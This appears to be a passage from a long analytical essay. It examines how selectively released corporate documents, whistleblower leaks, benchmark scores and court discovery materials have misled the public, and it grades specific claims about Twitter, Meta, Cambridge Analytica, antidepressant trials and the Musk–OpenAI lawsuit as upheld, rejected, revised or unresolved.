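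Musk also claimed that the government had paid Twitter millions of dollars to censor the public. Trump and others then used the Files to try to revive a lawsuit over their bans from the site. According to CNN (2023), Twitter's lawyers, who by then worked for Musk, responded that the documents contained no specific government demand to remove anything, and that when the FBI flagged tweets, it did not threaten Twitter with consequences for leaving them up. They said the payments reimbursed Twitter for time spent answering legal requests for user data, as US law allows.

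The company's lawyers wanted to win, and evidence of government coercion would have helped Trump, so their filing is not neutral. It still deserves some weight, because misleading a court is risky and Trump's lawyers had a strong reason to point to a demand if the Files contained one. The court never decided who had read the Files correctly, because the company settled in February 2025 (CNN, 2025).

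Other lawsuits produced evidence that Musk had not selected. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about government pressure on several platforms, the Supreme Court held in 2024 that the plaintiffs had no standing and called some of the lower courts' factual findings "clearly erroneous" (Michigan Public, 2024). In 2026 a judge dismissed a suit that two activists had brought against the partnership's researchers. The judge found no evidence that anyone had flagged one plaintiff's post to Facebook, according to the ruling quoted in Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026).

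The defenders also gained some support that year. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the Justice Department settled the *Murthy* case by agreeing to permanently bar three federal agencies, including CISA, from threatening to punish platforms that refuse to remove protected speech. But the Trump administration already agreed with the complaint, which was about its predecessor. Two lower courts had found in 2023 that officials had probably coerced platforms, but the Supreme Court threw out those rulings the next year, and no court ever made a final finding. The decree still lets officials give platforms information to use as they wish, which is roughly how Twitter's lawyers had described the FBI's flags.

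### Research by permission at Facebook

Platforms also release data to academics, who then publish under their own names. In 2020 Facebook gave researchers in Social Science One, a program for outside study of its data, figures on how users had viewed and shared millions of links. Facebook told them the data covered all its US users. The New York Times reported in September 2021 that the data left out about half of them, those who had not engaged with enough political pages for Facebook to estimate their politics. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed that the figures did not match a report on popular content that Facebook published in August. Facebook apologized and blamed a technical error. Including the missing users would probably have made the platform look less political, so the omission did not obviously benefit Facebook, and an accident is more plausible than a cover-up.

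The August report was the first that Facebook published on its most-viewed content, but the Times revealed that executives had shelved an earlier one, covering the first three months of 2021, because they worried about how it would look. The most-viewed link in the earlier report was a news story suggesting that a coronavirus vaccine might have killed a Florida doctor, which nearly 54 million US accounts had seen. Facebook said it had wanted to make fixes first, and released the report the day after the Times story. Until the Times story, readers could not count the report's absence against Facebook because they did not know it existed. A month later, Facebook answered a leak about Instagram and teenagers by publishing two of the slide decks with its own annotations.

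In July 2023, four papers came out of a much larger collaboration between Meta, Facebook's parent company, and academics studying the 2020 election. Three reported experiments lasting about three months, in which researchers replaced some users' ranked feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, or showed people less from sources that shared their politics. None of these changes significantly reduced political polarization. The fourth paper found that Facebook users saw politically segregated news, and that the company's algorithm made the segregation worse.

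Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful" polarization. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* objects that no serious critic had blamed those features alone, and that three months at the end of a bitter campaign may be too little time to change anybody's mind. Talia Stroud, one of the two lead academics, said the papers did not support all of Meta's statements. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, judged the research worthwhile but concluded that Meta had shaped which studies took place.

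A more serious problem emerged in 2024. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, had found that people with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people with Facebook's ranked feed. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, But Do They?*, pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to the ranked feed during the experiment, to slow false claims of voter fraud after the November 2020 election. The comparison group therefore saw unusually little content from untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues stood by their results for the period they had studied. Their measurements are sound, but readers who took them to describe Facebook's ordinary algorithm drew the wrong conclusion. Although the academics had real data and full control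 over their analysis, Meta could still change the product they were measuring.

### Drug trials and regulators' files

These cases show that companies' selections can mislead, but not how often they do. Researchers can measure this in medicine, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must submit its trials, including the failures, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the agency's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the articles in medical journals.

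The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 11 of these as successes and three in line with the FDA's judgment, and never published the other 22. A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94 percent, while the FDA judged 51 percent of all the trials positive. Selection also inflated the drugs' apparent benefit over a placebo by about a third, from 0.31 to 0.41 standard deviations. Each drug still beat the placebo in the FDA's data.

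Trials that the FDA judged positive were only about 3.2 times as likely to be published as successes (37 of 38) as trials it did not judge positive (11 of 36). Non-publication was much stronger evidence, because trials the FDA had not judged positive were about 23 times as likely to go unpublished (22 of 36) as those it had (1 of 38). Journal readers could not use this evidence because they did not know which trials were missing. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the papers or journals had rejected them.

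Turner and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, with 30 trials. Journals published all 15 positive trials. Of the other 15, journals left out six, presented two as successes and reported seven accurately. The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, a gap of 0.05, half the 0.10 found in the earlier comparison. By then US law required companies to register most drug trials publicly, which probably helped, though four drugs are a small sample. Technology companies have no equivalent of the FDA's files, so nobody can say whether their published research is more or less selective than the published research on these antidepressants.

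### Private tests of AI models

AI developers choose what to publish in their safety reports, and some also choose among their test scores. The website Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking users to pick the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site had let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

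Picking the best of many scores exaggerates quality even when all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and received scores 17 points apart, with four other models ranked between them. If chance typically moves each score by 15 points, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 30 points too high on average. The site's operators disputed the size of the effect, and new votes after a model's release should gradually remove the advantage.

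Choosing the best version of a model is fair if the company then releases that version. Meta advertised second place on the leaderboard for Llama 4 Maverick using an experimental version tuned for conversation, but the version that the public could download came 32nd when the Arena tested it.

### How the claims fared

The lawsuits that might have tested whether the government coerced Twitter ended in settlements, so that allegation remains unresolved.

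| Claim | What later evidence showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's own staff doubted the block on the New York Post story | Roth said the same in an interview outside the Files | Upheld |
| The Election Integrity Partnership got nearly 22 million tweets labeled | It collected that many for research and identified 2,890 as breaking the rules | Rejected |
| The partnership made no recommendations to platforms | Its messages recommended removals | Rejected |
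| A Twitter message named CISA as the source of a report | The message named CIS, a private nonprofit | Rejected |
| The government paid Twitter to censor | The payments covered the cost of legal requests for user data | Rejected |
| The government caused the block on the Post story | Musk's own release contains general warnings and no order; no independent record has settled it | Unresolved |
| Federal officials illegally coerced platforms | Two lower courts found coercion likely, the Supreme Court threw out their rulings over standing, and the case ended in a settlement | Unresolved |
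| Twitter limited users' reach because of their politics | The Files gave examples without a full count | Unresolved |
| Facebook's data for researchers covered all US users | About half were missing | Rejected |
| Facebook's August 2021 report on popular content was its first | It was the first published; executives had shelved an earlier one | Revised |
| Meta's election studies cleared its platforms of causing polarization | Short experiments found no significant change, and a lead researcher disputed Meta's account | Revised |
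| Facebook's ranked feed shows less untrustworthy content than a chronological one | True during the experiment, which overlapped with emergency changes to the feed | Revised |
| Antidepressants work as well as the journals reported | They beat a placebo, by about a quarter less than published | Revised |
| Llama 4 Maverick was the second-best model on Chatbot Arena | The version released to the public came 32nd | Rejected |

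## Documents leaked by whistleblowers

A leaker has to collect documents while still working for the company, whereas Musk's journalists searched Twitter's archive with its owner's permission. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, left in May 2021 with photographs of thousands of pages. They led to the Facebook Files, a Wall Street Journal series that began on September 13, 2021, and to a wave of stories in other outlets that October. Haugen and Jeff Horwitz, the Journal reporter she worked with, have since explained publicly how they did it, so we can see where documents were selected or left out.

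### How Haugen's documents reached the newspapers

Facebook gave its staff access to a great deal of internal material, including research that employees posted and discussed on Workplace, an internal version of Facebook. Frances Haugen's lawyers said that most of what she took was available to a large share of the staff, according to Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* (2021). She photographed her screen because downloads might have looked suspicious. A staff forum probably holds few of the private messages in which executives make decisions, so her documents were better evidence of what researchers had warned about than of why executives rejected their warnings.

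Frances Haugen's interests, her limited time and the reporter Jeff Horwitz all influenced which Facebook documents she copied. *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect One Year On* (Hendrix, 2022) is a transcript of a conversation between the two. Haugen had worked on civic misinformation, and cared most about countries where Facebook is many people's only internet. She trusted Horwitz partly because of his reporting on India. After moving to Puerto Rico for her health, she learned that Facebook did not let staff work from there, which left her only a few more weeks. Horwitz flew out, and she searched well beyond her own job, opening a slideshow that Instagram's leaders had shown to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Horwitz said he could not ask for particular documents, but agreed that he had pushed her. Haugen said his questions taught her what the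 public wanted to know, so his sense of what mattered influenced the collection before his newspaper had read it.

Lawyers made the next selection, for eight complaints that Haugen filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. If the agency wins, the law entitles a whistleblower to 10 to 30 percent of the penalties. A complaint to the SEC has to argue that a company misled its shareholders, so a document about violence in Ethiopia is used as evidence about what the company told investors. The CBS program 60 Minutes published some of the complaints' cover letters, and Haugen says she never authorized their publication.

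Reporters then had to establish that the documents were genuine. Horwitz could call former employees and tell them he had already seen their work. Asking the company for comment is another check, but it can expose the source. Haugen's lawyers warned her that Facebook would identify her as soon as reporters asked for comment, because it could see which pages she had opened. Those access records would also have helped Facebook spot a forgery. Facebook criticized how the documents were selected and interpreted but did not dispute their authenticity, and it published two of them itself. This is strong evidence that the cache was genuine.

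### What readers could check for themselves

Haugen gave the Journal permission to publish the documents in full, but it chose instead to quote from them in 11 major articles. She thought it could have written more about countries where English is not the main language. On a video call on October 7, 2021, she offered redacted copies to a group that grew to include 17 other US outlets, which agreed on a common publication date. Deccan Herald's *Inside the big Facebook leak*, a reprinted New York Times column, describes the Journal's team leaving the call early. Involving more newsrooms reduced the effect of one newspaper's choices, but they were all still choosing from what Haugen had photographed.

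The documents came out slowly, so for two years most people arguing about the leak had read only extracts. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues put the total at more than 1,300 documents in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. Their site, Gizmodo, worked with outside experts to remove private details and anything that might help criminals evade Facebook's defenses. It published the first 28 documents in April 2022, seven months after the Journal's first story, and its log listed 180 by June 2023, about 14 percent of the total. That October, Harvard opened a searchable archive of roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 documents, according to GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive*.

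Facebook said the extracts were misleading. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, accused the Journal of presenting "a deliberately lop-sided view of the wider facts", Gizmodo Australia reported. Zuckerberg made a similar complaint in a 1,300-word statement, according to *Here are the big takeaways from the Facebook Papers* (Subramaniam, 2021). Clegg's best point was that researchers propose many fixes, some with drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so a single memo showing a rejected proposal does not prove indifference.

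Haugen's cache of Facebook documents was certainly skewed, since she worked on safety and was looking for evidence of harm. Only Facebook had the files needed to check whether the cache was cherry-picked on any particular subject.

Outside data sometimes revealed a problem without leaked documents. Facebook had promised Congress that it would stop recommending political groups before the 2020 election. *The Markup*, a news site that monitored the feeds of a paid panel of Facebook users, found that the recommendations continued. Haugen's documents showed that Facebook knew about the problem. According to The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021), Facebook began investigating on the day the site published its findings in January 2021, and traced the problem partly to lists that took a day or two to update. Facebook also removed groups from the blocked list after seven days without political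 posts. It was still recommending political groups in June, though it calculated that they made up at most 0.2 percent of the groups recommended to the panel.

### Cross-check

The first Journal story described cross-check, a system that gave posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users extra review before Facebook removed them. By 2020 it covered at least 5.8 million people. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a confidential internal review from 2019 that called the favoritism "not publicly defensible" and said these users could break the rules "without any consequences".

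In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Meta says it built cross-check to avoid removing legitimate posts by mistake. Such mistakes were a real problem because Facebook was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, and even at 99 percent accuracy a million of them would be wrong.

The Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, published its findings on cross-check in December 2022. It had obtained information directly from the company, so it was not limited to the documents Haugen had taken. It found that the program protected users chosen largely for business reasons. Posts that Facebook had already identified as breaking its rules stayed up for more than five days on average while awaiting a decision. Meta could not show the Board that it tracked whether the extra review produced more accurate decisions.

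The Board has reason to be polite to the company that funds it, so its criticism is more convincing. Its findings support the Journal's main claim of unequal treatment, but they fit less well with the phrase "without any consequences", because the Board described delayed enforcement and a better chance of an exception. The older documents were more critical of Facebook, including a 2019 audit which found that the company was reviewing less than 10 percent of the posts cross-check had set aside. The system may have changed between that audit and the Board's inquiry.

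### Misinformation and investors

In one of her SEC complaints, Haugen alleged that Facebook had misled investors about its role in spreading misinformation and extremism around the 2020 election and the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Her documents included a company review which concluded that Facebook had not acted forcefully enough against Stop the Steal, the movement to overturn the election result. Facebook replied that the attackers and those who encouraged them were responsible. The review's conclusion and Facebook's reply can both be true, but they don't show what Facebook had told investors.

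Pension funds that owned Meta shares brought related claims in court, challenging 60 public statements and relying heavily on the Journal's articles. In September 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided which challenges could go forward in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The order shows how little a newspaper extract can prove on its own. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the court made no findings about what happened inside Facebook.

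The judge dismissed all 23 claims about the algorithm and harmful content. The funds had quoted internal reports without saying who wrote them, who received them or what data they covered. Some of the reports dated from 2017 to 2019, while the public statements dated from 2021. Only two of the 16 cross-check statements survived, and the judge relied on a separate Oversight Board report from October 2021 as well as the leaked audits. Most of the statements about Instagram and teenagers also survived. In all, the judge kept 14 of the 60 statements and let the funds try to repair most of the rest. The funds' lawyers, BLB&G, describe the motion to dismiss as denied "in substantial part" in *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*, which readers could easily take to mean that most of the case survived.

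The missing details mattered in the case of hate speech. Meta said that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found about 97 percent before any user reported it. A leaked report from March 2021 estimated that Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of hate speech. Both figures could be accurate, because the first is a share of the hate speech removed and the second is a share of all hate speech on Facebook. If users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 40, its software could have found 39 of those 40 while the other 960 stayed up. The leaked figure did not make Meta's figure false, but Meta's figure was a poor guide to how much hate speech remained.

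Another leaked analysis did conflict with Meta's figure. According to it, users had reported 98 percent of hate speech before Facebook found it. But nobody could tell the court who wrote the analysis, when, or from what data. The funds filed their complaint in October 2022, a year before Harvard opened its archive, so they had far fewer documents than readers could later search.

A similar difficulty arose with Facebook's user numbers. In a sample of about 5,000 new accounts, existing users had opened between 32 and 56 percent, while Meta had told investors that duplicates made up about 11 percent of all monthly users. The judge found that a small sample of new accounts did not show that the figure for all monthly users was wrong.

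### Christopher Wylie and Cambridge Analytica

Christopher Wylie had worked for Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that later served Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In March 2018 he alleged that the firm had obtained data on some 50 million Facebook users through a personality quiz. Alexander Nix, who ran the firm, had told the British Parliament that it did not use Facebook data. In *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Chris Wylie*, Wylie pointed to the firm's contract with Global Science Research, the company of the academic Aleksandr Kogan, whose app had collected the data.

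*Expert says Brexit campaign used data mined from Facebook* (2018) reported that Wylie also told members of Parliament he strongly believed the data had been used in the campaign for Brexit. EUobserver quoted him saying it was "completely reasonable" to think the referendum could have gone the other way. Cambridge Analytica replied that his documents did not support his testimony, according to Firstpost's *British lawmakers publish written evidence by Cambridge Analytica whistleblower Christopher Wylie*.

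The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had searched the firm's offices under warrant and examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) confirmed that the firm had combined Facebook data from Kogan with large amounts of purchased data, mostly about American voters. It found no involvement in Brexit beyond some early inquiries involving data from the UK Independence Party, which went no further. BNN Bloomberg's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Involved in Brexit Campaign, ICO Says* reports that the Commissioner's simplest reason for this conclusion was that the harvested data concerned Americans.

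The difference between the two claims follows from what Wylie could have known. He left the firm in 2014, after it had hired Kogan's company but two years before the referendum. He had a contract to support the first claim but mostly inference for the second.

The ICO also examined AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that was linked to Cambridge Analytica and placed Facebook advertisements for several pro-Brexit groups. Facebook had initially reported that two of these groups, Vote Leave and BeLeave, had shared three target audiences. AggregateIQ attributed this to a junior employee's mistake, which was corrected the next day. The ICO found no evidence that the groups had used each other's data for advertising.

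The most famous part of the story was the firm's claimed power to manipulate voters. The ICO concluded that the firm's models came mainly from off-the-shelf tools and that its staff worried about their bosses' public claims. Journalists who treated the firm's sales pitch as a confession had misread it. The ICO did not measure whether the advertisements changed any votes.

Lucas (2020), a former member of Parliament, disputed the letter in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions* and emphasized that it confirmed the use of unlawfully obtained data to support Trump. The investigation had gaps because several senior figures refused interviews and some devices were encrypted or damaged. Still, an investigator with search warrants and the firm's servers is in a much better position to find evidence of a Brexit campaign than a former employee who was not there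 at the time.

### Peiter Zatko and Twitter's security

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker also called Mudge, ran security at Twitter from late 2020 until the company fired him in January 2022. That summer he filed complaints with the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. CNN and the Washington Post published redacted copies in August. Zatko alleged that roughly half the staff had access to sensitive live systems, that Twitter had broken a 2011 agreement with the FTC to protect user data, and that executives had misled the board about it. Twitter called this a false narrative and said it had fired him for poor performance.

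As head of security, Zatko could see more than Haugen could from a product team. He was also responsible for the defenses he criticized, so he had a reason to blame their weaknesses on his superiors, and Twitter had a reason to blame him.

Evidence from before Zatko joined Twitter makes his general account of weak security plausible. In July 2020 hackers tricked employees into giving up login details and took over the accounts of Barack Obama and Joe Biden. New York's financial regulator later reported that Twitter had no chief information security officer at the time. In August 2022 a jury convicted a former employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, for conduct in 2014 and 2015. Neither case shows how good Twitter's controls were in 2021, or what executives told the board that year.

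In September 2022, a judge let Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying Twitter, add Peiter Zatko's whistleblower allegations about the company to his case. A trial might have tested the allegations, but Musk completed the purchase in October, before it took place.

### Meta's estimate of its revenue from scams

In November 2025 Horwitz, who had moved to Reuters, reported on another set of Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the stories. Late in 2024 Meta projected that 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta blocked advertisers only when its software was at least 95 percent certain they were committing fraud, and charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices to discourage them.

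Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave "a selective view" and that the estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said Meta had later found the true figure to be lower, but declined to give it.

Stone may be right that the estimate was too high, but executives evidently thought it good enough to manage by. After presenting a plan to Zuckerberg, they set targets to cut the figure from 10.1 percent to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 percent in 2027. Meta's refusal to give the corrected figure also counts somewhat against the company, although lawsuits and an SEC investigation gave its lawyers an ordinary reason not to disclose it.

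Readers can also go wrong by shortening the claim to say that a tenth of Meta's revenue came from scams. The 10.1 percent also included illegal gambling, sexual services and banned medical products. A separate internal document put revenue from scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion a year, a little over 4 percent of revenue.

The documents came from finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams over four years, and Horwitz also reported material favorable to Meta, such as managers congratulating staff on reducing scams. Both facts make the selection look less one-sided than Stone suggested. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54 percent of payment-related scam losses in 2023, which supports the documents' account but cannot confirm the percentage they give.

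A second Reuters story, in December, reported that Meta had cut banned advertisements from 19 to 9 percent of its Chinese revenue in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team responsible, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. One document attributed a pause in the team's work to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had asked for greater efforts against scams everywhere. Reuters could not establish what Zuckerberg had said, and a brief phrase in someone else's summary is not enough to determine it.

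### How often whistleblowers are right

Legal records cover many more accusations than these famous cases, though most concern fraud in finance and health care. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue companies for defrauding the US government and keep part of any money recovered. The Justice Department investigates each suit and decides whether to join. Christina Orsini Broderick's 2007 study in the *Columbia Law Review* covered suits from 1987 to 2004. The department joined about 22 percent of them. About 95 percent of the suits it joined produced a payment, compared with about 8 percent of the rest.

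About 27 percent of all the suits led to a payment, compared with 95 percent of those the government joined and 8 percent of the rest. These rates don't measure how often whistleblowers are right. Companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid a trial, and judges dismiss some true accusations because the whistleblower cannot supply enough detail or somebody else sued first. The government's help also makes a case easier to win, so its lawyers and investigators explain part of the gap between the suits it joined and the rest.

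Other well-known research starts from accusations that have already succeeded. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees had exposed about 17 percent of them. To keep out frivolous cases, they excluded lawsuits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for small sums. This made sense for a study of who exposes fraud, but it removed most of the false accusations that a study of accuracy would need to count.

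Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal (2010) compared companies that employees had accused of financial misconduct with similar companies, and found that the accused companies were more likely to correct their accounts later. This is good evidence that such accusations are informative, but it doesn't show what share were true, because a company can correct its accounts for other reasons and a guilty one may never do so.

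Tips that stay out of court are harder to judge. The SEC received almost 25,000 in the 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and paid awards to 47 people, mostly for older tips. Nobody outside the agency can say how many of the other tips were true. In recent years, companies that use hotlines run by NAVEX, a compliance software firm, have confirmed a little under half of the internal reports they investigated. Most of those reports concern workplace conduct, and the companies are judging accusations against themselves or their own staff.

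None of these numbers is the probability that the next leak from a technology company is accurate. Reporters reject weak tips before publication, so published leaks should be accurate more often than complaints in general, but nobody has measured how much more often. In the cases above, the better guide was whether the leaker had documents for the specific claim and had been in a position to know.

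### How the leaked claims fared

| Claim | What later evidence showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook enforced its rules more gently for prominent users | The Oversight Board found extra protection, and delays of more than five days on average | Upheld |
| Prominent users could break the rules without consequences | The Board found delay and a better chance of an exception; older audits showed that most posts went unreviewed | Revised |
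| Facebook had stopped recommending political groups | The Markup's panel still received some in June 2021, though few by Facebook's count | Rejected |
| Facebook misled investors about misinformation | A judge dismissed the related investor claims for lack of detail, without deciding the facts | Unresolved |
| Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users | The ICO confirmed that it held data from Kogan; later estimates reached 87 million people | Upheld |
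| Cambridge Analytica used that data in the Brexit campaign | The ICO found only early inquiries, and the data concerned Americans | Rejected |
| Cambridge Analytica had unusually powerful tools | The ICO found mostly standard software and staff who doubted the firm's boasts | Revised |
| Twitter misled its board and regulators about security | Musk bought the company before a court could test Zatko's account | Unresolved |
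| Scams and banned goods brought in 10.1 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue | Meta says the true figure is lower but has not given it | Unresolved |
| Zuckerberg ordered Meta to disband its China anti-scam team | One ambiguous phrase suggests his involvement; Meta denies the order | Unresolved |

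## Documents obtained through lawsuits

Meta could decline to give Reuters a corrected figure for its scam revenue, but a company being sued has less freedom to stay silent. Opposing lawyers can demand documents that a leaker would not think to copy, then question under oath the people who wrote them. Discovery therefore brings out private messages and personal notes, which Haugen's files mostly lacked, but the lawyers who choose which documents to use are all trying to win a case.

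### From the duty to preserve to unsealing

In US federal courts, a company must keep files that might matter to a lawsuit as soon as it can reasonably expect one, even before anyone sues. Its lawyers normally send staff a notice, known as a litigation hold, telling them not to delete those files. A plaintiff has the same duty and usually knows first that a case is coming.

Each side then sends the other requests for categories of documents, written questions, and requests for admission, which ask it to admit or deny a particular fact. Judges allow requests that are relevant and proportionate to the case, and these can cover material stored outside the company's own servers. SDNY Blog reports that in the New York Times' suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, a judge granted part of the newspaper's request for employees' direct messages on X. OpenAI had argued that California law prevented it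 from asking its staff for access. *Federal Judge Says X Corp. Must Turn Over Tesla, SpaceX Emails* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a similar ruling in Texas, where Elon Musk's companies X and xAI are suing OpenAI. The judge saw reason to believe that Musk had used his accounts at other companies for X or xAI business.

Nobody can read every file, so the two sides negotiate whose accounts to search and which search terms to use. In the Texas case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026) heard a dispute over such matters in January, and by May it had three more motions about documents before it. Searches also miss many relevant documents. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron tested searches of a database of about 40,000 documents that lawyers were using to defend a lawsuit over a train accident. The lawyers believed they were finding at least 75 percent of the relevant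 documents, but they were finding about 20 percent. One reason was that people involved had written "unfortunate situation" instead of "accident." Search software has improved since then, but searchers still have to guess how the writers expressed themselves.

In a lawsuit, a company may withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, but it must list what it withholds so that the other side can object. Copying a lawyer into an email does not make it privileged, and privilege does not protect communications that furthered a crime or fraud. In 1998 a Minnesota court relied on that exception when it ordered cigarette makers to hand over about 39,000 documents that they had claimed were privileged.

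Most of what a company hands over stays private under a protective order, which lets each side mark documents as confidential or restrict them to the other side's outside lawyers. The public usually sees a document only if a lawyer chooses to attach it to a court filing or show it at trial. A party that wants to keep an exhibit sealed must give the judge a good reason.

Exhibits from lawsuits are in one respect a narrower selection than a leak, because lawyers for both sides pick them to win specific legal points. But the selection is easier to challenge, because each side's lawyers can search the same documents for anything their opponents left out.

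### The rule of completeness

Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a party insist that the jury hear omitted context along with an extract, matters especially for diaries. Hearsay rules generally let a party use an opponent's own words against them, but do not let people offer their own earlier statements as proof that those statements are true. Otherwise, anyone could manufacture a defense by writing it down. Under those rules alone, a jury could hear a diarist's most damaging sentence without the next one, which explained it.

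Some courts used to exclude the rest of a partly quoted document as hearsay. Since December 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 106 has allowed the completing passage even if it is hearsay, and has covered unrecorded spoken statements. The judge still has to decide that fairness requires the addition. A diarist could use the rule to introduce the rest of a paragraph quoted misleadingly, but probably not an entry from another month about having good intentions. The rule applies only at trial, so lawyers can still quote selectively in their written arguments, and companies can do so on their websites.

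### Greg Brockman's journal

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable purpose by building a for-profit business. Discovery gave his lawyers Brockman's private notes from 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to raise more money. *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* (Swift, 2026) reports that the notes and Brockman's sworn testimony about them became public in filings unsealed in January 2026.

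OpenAI accepted that the notes were genuine and accused Musk of cherry-picking them. It published longer passages beside his excerpts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). The notes often mention a "B-corp", which here means a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

| Musk's filing | The surrounding text | What the context changes |
|---|---|---|
| Musk insisted that OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavor | Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into a B-corp or an ordinary company that would still be "essentially philanthropic" | A great deal: he was discussing a for-profit structure, though he wanted the nonprofit to survive in some form |
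| "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" | Ilya Sutskever, another founder, had said he could be "made happy in the non-profit world" | Little: the preference was real, though not fixed |
| "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because it would be a lie if they converted three months later | Brockman then drafted a different message: they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went | A great deal: he was working out what he could honestly say |
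| Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting the for-profit | The sentence ends "just without him", and shortly before it Brockman predicts a nasty fight if they convert | Something: Brockman was imagining a future dispute over excluding Musk, but he expected Musk to be right |
| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | Musk had just encouraged them to try raising money | Little: Brockman was condemning a step that he had considered |

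The complaint about context is strongest for the first excerpt. Even so, the cropped phrase appears in the judge's account of the facts. In FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk had insisted throughout the discussions that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". She acknowledged in a footnote that the parties might disagree about how to frame the facts.

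OpenAI also reproduced only selected passages. The company marked a cut right after Brockman's prediction about Musk's story. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* (2026) pointed out that it omitted a September entry in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" It also omitted an entry, which the judge quoted, from days after the November notes. Under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that they might "flip to a for profit".

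OpenAI also said that Musk and his staff knew of the founders' preference, but the published passages do not prove it. The central question is what the founders told Musk. Brockman's notes show him rejecting an unconditional promise. But according to the judge's order, he had told a Musk employee in September that he would like to continue with the nonprofit structure, and in January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. Those messages could be honest statements of a provisional plan or reassurance from people who had already decided to abandon the nonprofit structure.

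### What the judge and the jury decided

On January 15, 2026, Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial after ruling that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman intended to deceive Musk. At that stage a judge must view the evidence in the light most favorable to the side opposing the motion, here Musk. She was deciding whether a reasonable jury might believe him, and did not find that Brockman had lied. Ten months earlier, when Musk asked her to block OpenAI's conversion, he had to show that he would probably win. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she called the emails he relied on "highly suggestive" but insufficient, and the existence of a charitable trust a "toss-up".

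Musk's lawyer told Bloomberg that the January ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Two news outlets went further, leaving out words in ways that made Brockman's journal look worse for him. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* claimed that Brockman had called the nonprofit commitment "a lie", leaving out the "if" on which his sentence depended. It also quoted the judge as writing that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", without the words "could be read to". Tom's Hardware dropped the "not" from Brockman's remark that it was "not super clear" how to reach a for-profit structure.

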